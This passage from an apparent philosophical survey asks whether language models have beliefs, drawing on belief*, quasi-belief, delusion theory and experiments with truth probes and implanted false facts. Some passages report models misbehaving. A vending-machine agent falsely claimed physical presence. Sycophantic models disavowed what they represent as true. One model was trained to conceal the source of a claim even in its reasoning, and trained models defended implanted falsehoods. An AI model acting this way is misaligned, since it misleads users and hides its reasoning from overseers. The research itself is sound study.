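In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving iron's atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Newer models may well answer the manganese question reliably. More generally, he doubts that any sharp line separates a model's beliefs* from its "wobbly responding", and recommends ascribing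 a belief* whenever the description is good enough for the purpose.

The term "belief*" is easiest to apply to a machine that moves around. Suppose a robot nursing assistant left some pills in a drawer, and someone has since moved them. If the robot returns to that drawer, we naturally explain this by saying that it thinks the pills are there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk and that "belief" will come to mean what "belief*" means now.

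### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers introduced a more permissive term, "quasi-belief". *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Chalmers takes this definition from interpretivists, who think that meeting it is all there is to believing, but he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. If a chatbot quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, we can expect it to give that solution, and we need not first decide whether it has a mind. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap"; even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some.

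Quasi-belief is a broad category that includes most ordinary belief, not a halfway point between believing and not believing, as its name might suggest. Human believers have quasi-beliefs too, because we can interpret their behaviour as that of believers. The category does not help with the Capgras patient, because people disagree about whether his behaviour as a whole is that of a man who believes in the impostor.

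Congdon objects that a single prompt telling a model to act as a villain instantly reverses its quasi-beliefs, and that anything so easily reversed is better described as a prediction than as a psychological state. Chalmers accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs where their behaviour is too inconsistent, but thinks it is consistent enough elsewhere for us to ascribe many. The response to the villain prompt may not be inconsistent in this sense. An actor playing a villain also starts talking differently at once, and nobody supposes that the actor's beliefs have changed.

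### Graded belief for minimal agents

Neither belief* nor quasi-belief is designed to describe a state that plays only part of belief's role. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) offers a way to do this. Shevlin first argues that belief is a fairly shallow concept, one that can apply to things that work very differently inside. The verb "fly" is shallow, since birds, helicopters and rockets all fly. Nausea is a deeper concept, tied to particular bodily processes, so we should not expect a chatbot to feel sick. Shevlin therefore suggests treating chatbots as minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

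A chatbot's beliefs would differ from a person's. Many that it acquires from a user last only as long as the conversation, and it would not feel anguish at giving up a cherished one. But Shevlin notes that people's beliefs also vary a great deal, from religious convictions to beliefs about where they left their glasses. Shevlin cites Egan's proposal about the Capgras delusion and concludes that we should place attitudes on several continuous scales, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much emotion they carry. On these scales, a chatbot's state could be belief-like yet differ from both a human belief and the states of a chess computer, which concern only the game.

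This gives Egan's approach a use outside psychiatry, one of the things his critics found lacking. But Shevlin borrows only the idea that belief's role has separable parts, and does not claim that anything in a chatbot lies between believing and imagining. The proposal is also only a sketch. Until someone finds out where a chatbot's states fall on these scales, calling them belief-like helps us predict what it will do no more than saying that a patient "bimagines" a delusion helps us predict what the patient will do.

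### Will ordinary belief do?

These terms would be unnecessary if chatbots simply had beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use existing theories of belief to assess language models instead of devising a new category. They ask whether the models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a system trained to predict words can only be parroting them.

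Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. Beliefs and desires are supposed to combine into plans, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be explained this way. The behaviour of models in games is suggestive, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the data inconclusive. They therefore leave open whether the system does enough with what it represents, which is much the same question that is in dispute about delusions. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that there is no definite fact about how our present concepts apply to language models, which is close to Schwitzgebel's view of in-between cases.

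Some evidence suggests that ordinary belief is enough to describe the best models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted capable models' answers to 16 different prompts well, and that adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Their prompts all concerned yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, so the result does not show that one number would also predict a model's behavior on longer tasks.

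Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey positions for and against attributing beliefs to language models. The boldest argument for belief is that we say, and mean literally, that chatbots answer questions. Answering normally involves beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answers, we are justified in saying that it believes. This argument is too quick, because the Capgras patient also answers questions, and we can still ask whether he believes his answers. Chatbots call for further caution because, as Shevlin points out, a system trained on human writing would talk about its beliefs and feelings whether or not it had any.

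At the other extreme, some sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, and others as a useful fiction. Shevlin has a good reply to the view that chatbots only play roles. We can predict how an actor's character will behave because a real person with real intentions is playing the part. So anyone who says that a chatbot merely plays a role should explain what is playing it, and how that thing takes in new information and cooperates with others without any beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a moderate position, urging more caution about ascribing consciousness to models than about ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires.

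### Acceptance, in-between belief and bimagination in a chatbot

Shevlin applies Egan's work on delusions to language models, and Schwitzgebel applies his own idea of in-between belief to machines, though mainly because machines may not be conscious. The more detailed comparisons below extend the three accounts in ways that Frankish, Schwitzgebel and Egan might not accept.

#### A premise from a prompt

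If a user writes "Assume the bridge is closed and plan my journey", a chatbot will normally use this premise throughout its answer, but it will not carry it into a separate conversation. The lawyer's acceptance that her client is innocent is similar, since it is also confined to a context and does not rest on evidence. But Frankish's account requires a motive for following the policy, and a chatbot may not need one, because its training has already disposed it to follow instructions. Dub's version of acceptance fits better because it does not require a motive.

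Unlike the patient, a chatbot can also usually report, if asked, that it is only assuming the bridge is closed. An instruction can change a model's answers without giving it a new premise. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma model answered 99 per cent of general factual questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 12 per cent in an "opposite day" game. To count as accepting the false answers, the model would also have to reason from them.

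#### Different behaviour in different settings

Schwitzgebel's Ben read that a bridge was closed and still drove towards it the next morning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user gives a chatbot the same news and then runs the rest of the conversation 20 times. In ten runs the user asks whether the bridge is open, and the chatbot says no every time. In the other ten the user asks for a route to work, and eight of the routes cross the bridge. The chatbot has some of the dispositions required for the belief* that the bridge is closed and lacks others, so it is an in-between case of belief*. If it is unconscious, it falls short of ordinary belief for that reason as well.

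The comparison would fail if the chatbot said that the bridge was closed in six runs out of ten and also avoided it in six out of ten. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so matching rates might reflect only a middling degree of confidence, like the juror's. In-between belief requires responses to differ between kinds of situation, not just from one attempt to the next.

#### A role that leaks

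The closest equivalent of bimagination would be a role that carries over into answers the chatbot gives in earnest. Shevlin describes "Claudius", the nickname of a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said that it would deliver goods to customers wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin treats this as confabulation, but one could also say that the role of a human shopkeeper had carried over into statements about a real business. Like many delusions, these claims had little connection with anything else the system did or could do.

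A better-documented kind of leak runs in the opposite direction, from the model's information into the fiction. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models on 480 scenes in which a character could not know some fact. Eleven models with publicly available weights often wrote the character as if it knew the fact, even though most of them could correctly state what the character perceived. Bimagination would require the fiction to affect what the model says outside it.

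The leaked claim would also have to persist after the user ends the role-play and asks for the truth, while having few effects on other answers. Gemma showed part of this pattern after a conversation about chakras. Its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts. Its accuracy on questions about its own identity also fell, from 90 to 63 per cent, so the change was not confined to chakras. The model may also have just been matching the tone of the conversation, which would not require a state between belief and imagination.

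### Who would the believer be?

When a man says that an impostor has replaced his wife, the delusion is clearly his, but a chatbot's attitudes could be attributed to several different things. Whether those attitudes look uneven depends partly on which one we choose. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the options.

One candidate is the network itself, but the same network can play a doctor in one conversation and a villain in another, so it seems to have no consistent set of beliefs. A piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because it may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas. A third candidate is the network as it runs in a single conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company switches models partway through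 the conversation.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. A chatbot runs its network again for each word or part of a word, and Birch thinks that little besides the transcript connects one run with the next, so the impression of a lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores results of its earlier processing and uses them at every step. They cite research in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude had written any of the new line, a feature representing "rabbit" became active in the network, and it then steered the line towards that ending. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would read the same text but would not inherit the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a conversation that switches models in this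 way contains two successive minds, whereas Chalmers sees one thread.

They also consider personas, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. If the persona is the believer, Congdon's example of the villain is no longer a problem, because the assistant and the villain are different believers and neither has changed its mind. The two may differ internally as well as in what they say. Beckmann and Butlin report a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the internal signal for whether a model represents a claim as true depends on which persona it has adopted.

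Other evidence suggests that some beliefs belong to the network, or at least to something its characters share. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to believe, for instance, that they were worthless. The trained belief appeared more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting tested, and it persisted across roles.

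If each conversation or persona is a separate believer, some of the unevenness disappears, because it came from treating several believers as one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified element 27 as both iron and cobalt within a single reply. Congdon divides the believer further, suggesting that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single words or parts of words. Then no believer would last long enough to contradict itself or to act on its beliefs, so ascribing beliefs would no longer help us predict what the chatbot will do.

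## Do experiments on language models find states that need an intermediate category?

If language models have states that only partly play the role of belief, experiments should turn up cases where a model treats a claim as true in some ways but not in others. Such cases are easy to find, but most have several possible explanations. The model may be unsure of the claim or role-playing, the context may have changed between questions, or the researchers may not have measured what they meant to. A partial match to a believer's profile is a good explanation only when these others fail.

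Researchers do have one advantage over psychiatrists. They can record what happens inside a model, alter it, and see what the model then does.

### What would a belief inside a network look like?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like.

- Accuracy: where the model ought to know the facts, it mostly represents true claims as true, such as that Paris is in France.
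- Coherence: if it represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it does the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: it marks truth in the same way for claims about cities and claims about numbers.
- Use: if researchers alter the model so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, it stops recommending an umbrella for the rain.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy, coherence and use roughly correspond to the roles of evidence, inference and action in belief, but none of the standards corresponds to emotion. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is included mainly to help researchers, because it lets them read a model's beliefs on subjects they haven't tested.

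These standards apply to a model's general way of marking claims as true, whereas a delusion is a single state in a mind that may otherwise work normally. A man with the Capgras delusion could do well on all four if tested on geography and arithmetic. Similarly, a model with middling scores need not have any particular state between believing and not believing.

To apply the standards, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activity. They give the model many sentences that they have labelled true or false, and record the numbers that represent each sentence at some point in the network. The probe learns to sort the sentences into true and false using only these numbers. It often does this by finding a single direction in the space of possible activity, with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards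 the other.

A probe can sort true sentences from false ones without tracking truth itself. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one that sorted common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had found something that coincided with truth only in the sentences its makers had used. Requiring a probe's outputs to be logically coherent doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a probe tracking "most Westerners believe this" would be about as coherent as one tracking "this is true".

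A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. A probe could read what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state from the activity of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. But intervening on that activity did not produce the expected change in the model's predictions, so by the standard of use, the information did not count as a belief.

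### Moderate coherence

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards. They trained probes on the main stream of activity that runs through a model's layers and on individual attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy and also on use, since pushing the activity along the direction a probe found reliably changed what the model did next. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

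This could be a partial profile, in which a model acts on its representations without fully reconciling them. Uncertainty might also explain it. Vicidomini (2026) found that the signal for truth lies along a single axis when a model has learned a fact well and spreads out when it has learned the fact less well. A probe that measures only one direction could therefore give inconsistent readings for facts the model has barely learned.

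The probes may also be at fault. In earlier work, Bürger and colleagues found that truth involves at least two directions, one of which depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe that doesn't separate the two will make the model look confused about negation when it isn't. Truth directions are also sensitive to what comes before a sentence, according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). That is reasonable when the earlier text is evidence, but it means that the same sentence can get different readings in different contexts.

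We also can't infer from a moderate average what any single representation is like. A hypothetical model that scores 0.7 might be somewhat incoherent about everything, or perfectly coherent about seven subjects in ten and incoherent about the rest. Researchers could learn more by measuring coherence only for facts that the model states correctly every time. If coherence stayed moderate for those facts, and better probes didn't raise it, a partial profile would be more likely.

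### Facts implanted by training

A closer parallel to a delusion is a single false claim that researchers have put into an otherwise well-informed model. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They compared putting the claim in the model's instructions, editing the parts of the network that store the relevant fact, and training the model further on some 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true. They then measured how far the model generalised the claim, how well it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembled that of real knowledge.

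One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generalisation, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test defence, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a passage, or had a second model argue with it over four turns.

Editing the network worked badly. Models that had the claim only in their instructions used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Models trained on documents used the claim and defended it, and sometimes urged the model challenging them to accept it. Having a similarly trained reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference.

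Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find what was false in a passage stating the law, it correctly picked out the law.

This looks like a partial profile, and it isn't easy to explain away. A model that was merely unsure would probably waver within each kind of task, instead of using the law in one and rejecting it in the other. The request to find an error is a leading question, but trained models usually failed to find the error when the claim was more plausible, so the question can't be the whole explanation. Role-play is harder to rule out. The model may have learned to write as if physics were different, and the request for criticism may have ended the role-play. It may also have kept the correct law and the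 false one as separate beliefs, with each kind of question bringing out a different one. That would be the sort of divided mind Lewis and Stalnaker describe, and explaining it would not require a new attitude.

Whatever the explanation, the gravity model is almost the opposite of the Capgras patient, who defends a claim that he hardly acts on. The model relies on a claim that it rejects when asked to be critical. It is more like Juliet, the professor whose judgments of her students conflict with her considered opinion about race.

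#### A resemblance to hypotheses

The same research may come closest to providing evidence for bimagination. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only highly plausible ones, such as invented recent news. One probe relied partly on features connected with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model represented implanted claims somewhat like hypotheses.

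A state that guides a model's work as a belief does, but is marked internally as hypothetical, is roughly what Egan describes. However, the probe may have detected the invented documents' style. It relied partly on features that respond to how normal a text is, and the documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. We also don't know whether the resemblance to hypotheses affects behaviour. To support Egan, an experiment would have to show that removing this resemblance makes the gravity model defend its law.

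#### Is a stubborn belief a deeper one?

The tests of defence give a model a higher score for sticking to a claim when challenged, even though a believer should give up a false claim after hearing good arguments. The Capgras patient, whom no one can talk out of his claim, would get the highest score. He would do badly on the tests of generalisation, because he doesn't infer that his wife is missing.

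In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted one model that would believe any claim placed between special markers in its instructions, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on invented documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim, and then tested it on new claims. They counted an answer as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the instructions. On simple questions, the share of answers showing belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

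The trained model backed down more easily when challenged than models trained on a single claim. In one test, the user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. A model that backs down at that point may have only been following instructions, or it may be giving authoritative references appropriate weight.

In a smaller test, the untrained model acted on a claim 30 per cent of the time, but did so without citing its instructions only 8 per cent of the time. It resembled Dub's dinner guests, who know they are only supposing something. The trained model seems more like guests who no longer realise they are supposing it, which is how Dub pictures people with delusions.

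Alternatively, the model may just have learned not to mention its instructions. Sutradhar and Roger raise this worry about a further stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim only if it never named the source, even in its written reasoning. This stage trained the same behaviour they used to measure belief, so a higher score afterwards was weaker evidence of belief.

The researchers therefore also used a method that estimates which words the activity in the middle of the network points towards. In the untrained model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when it processed a false claim. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. This is good evidence against the possibility that the trained model plays along while internally representing the claim as false. It is weaker evidence against role-play, because a model might not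 represent a claim as false while writing fiction either. It would help to know how often such words appear when the model is writing fiction.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Some apparent gaps between models' statements and their actions come from poor measurement. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared models' stated conclusions with their subsequent actions. When a program extracted the conclusions from free text, they didn't match the actions in 26.4 per cent of cases for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Flash-Lite. But the program often picked up an option that the model had mentioned only in passing. When the models had to label their decisions explicitly, the mismatch fell to 0.7 per cent for Haiku and 1.8 per cent for Flash-Lite.

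Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a gap between models' stated probabilities and their decisions that is harder to dismiss. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill and decides to treat 50 of them. If the 30 per cent reflects all the information the model uses, about 15 patients in each half should be ill. If 20 of the treated patients are ill and only 10 of the others, the decisions reflected information that the stated probability left out.

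Models showed such gaps in four medical settings, though the gaps were small for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent with such a gap as one that must "know more than they say". The gap could be a mild partial profile, with slightly different information behind the model's words and its decisions. It could also arise because the researchers used separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Two conversations may therefore contain slightly different opinions, as two doctors' reports may, and a second opinion can improve a diagnosis even when both doctors say exactly what they think.

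Other gaps come from how a model turns its confidence into a choice. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above a third. A model that puts the probability at 60 per cent and refuses the bet seems not to believe its own figure. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability when a decision was framed as a bet, but that this shift was fairly systematic. One degree of belief, combined with a stricter threshold for betting, could therefore explain both the figure and the refusal. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

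The finding that a second number did not detectably improve predictions is the most direct evidence here against a partial profile. If a model had one set of dispositions for stating probabilities and another for making decisions, two numbers should have predicted its answers better than one. But the questions concerned patients, players in a game of deception and the results of social science experiments, all matters on which a model would ordinarily have some degree of confidence. None involved a claim like the inverse cube law, where we have more reason to expect a mismatch.

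#### An excuse that researchers can remove

Sycophantic models tell users what they want to hear. *Belief Without Justification* (2026) describes models that represent a claim as true but disavow it as soon as a user says they believe the opposite. In ten of the eleven models tested, this tendency depended on a single block of connections in the network. Weakening the dominant pattern in that block reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, while strengthening it made models sycophantic on otherwise neutral questions.

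The user's opinion seems to mask a disposition that the model still has, much as the friend's presence does in Tumulty's example of the surprise party. When the researchers weaken the user's influence, the model shows the disposition more often. This is good reason to treat that influence as an excusing condition rather than a sign that the model only half-believes the claim. The dispute about patients lacks such evidence, because nobody can remove a husband's anxiety and see whether he then looks for his wife.

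### Do internal measurements mean anything without behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't show that a model has beliefs, because other states could pass the same tests. Like a belief, an acceptance in Bratman's sense affects what an agent does, has to fit with other premises, and can concern any subject. To distinguish the two, one has to check whether the state changes with the evidence or with what is at stake, and a probe that sorts true sentences from false ones doesn't test this. Such a probe also doesn't show whether a model has one set of beliefs or several that are active at different times.

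Ordinary truth probes usually classified an implanted false claim as true, whether the model had learned it from thousands of documents or had only been given it in its instructions. The two cases differed when someone challenged the model.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by studying behaviour in varied settings. They draw an analogy with research on electric fish, which adjust their electrical signals to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists had to watch the fish catch prey before they realised that narrow signals indicated prey and broad ones were mostly communication. They could then find the mechanism that filters the two. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the user's requests, the tools available, the earlier conversation and the training.

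The best reply is that behavioural evidence has the same weakness. Sutradhar and Roger's model might act on a false claim because it believes it or because training has taught it to hide where the claim came from, and its answers could be the same in both cases. Varying the stakes doesn't always help, since high stakes also make believers cautious, as in Noordhof's example of the unloaded gun. In the sycophantic models, the internal evidence revealed the disagreement between what the model represented and what it told the user.

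Besides, the objection applies mainly to probes used in a single setting. Researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes separately while recording a model's activity, and see which alters its representation of the claim. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a test would be a research task in itself, which is true, but that doesn't mean it is impossible. They also accept that internal methods have a role. They are right that behavioural evidence is needed too, but Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires it. Mendozza and Søgaard, for example, had to change their directions and observe what the models did to show that the directions mattered.

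### Separate scores or a new category?

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in the models tested, and recommends measuring how far models depart from coherence instead of asking whether they fit a theory completely. The work on implanted claims similarly measures belief by depth. The question is whether a name such as "in-between belief" or "bimagination" would add anything to these measurements.

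Suppose we give the gravity model invented scores of 0.8 for generalisation and 0.3 for defence. We would then expect it to use its law in a new physics problem but abandon it under criticism. Saying that the model half-believes the law adds nothing to this and may even obscure it. The scores are useful only if we keep them separate, because the Capgras patient might score 0.3 for generalisation and 0.8 for defence, and "half-believes" would describe him too.

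A category would add information beyond the scores if it let us predict results we hadn't yet measured, which would require the same combination of scores to recur. One combination did recur in the implanted-fact experiments. Models used claims from their instructions in tasks, then often gave them up when challenged. We can expect this pattern just from knowing that a claim came from the instructions, but "supposition" and "acceptance" are already reasonable names for it. Highly implausible claims, by contrast, tended to do worse on generalisation, defence and internal representation alike, which looks more like a shallower version of belief than a separate kind of state.

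The scores leave out causes. A model that abandons a claim to please the user could score as low on defending it as a model that has changed its mind, but only the first model's score would recover if researchers weakened its sycophancy. The term "in-between belief" doesn't distinguish these models either. "Acceptance" might, if it specified why a model maintained the claim, but that would be a familiar category.

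An intermediate category would therefore add nothing to the separate scores in the experiments so far. Smolin and Wilder's method could show whether this holds for the most puzzling cases. Researchers could ask models with implanted claims many kinds of question, including requests to calculate, bet and criticise, and check whether a second number now improved the predictions. If it did, and the two numbers formed the same pattern for many unrelated claims, researchers would have found a state worth naming.
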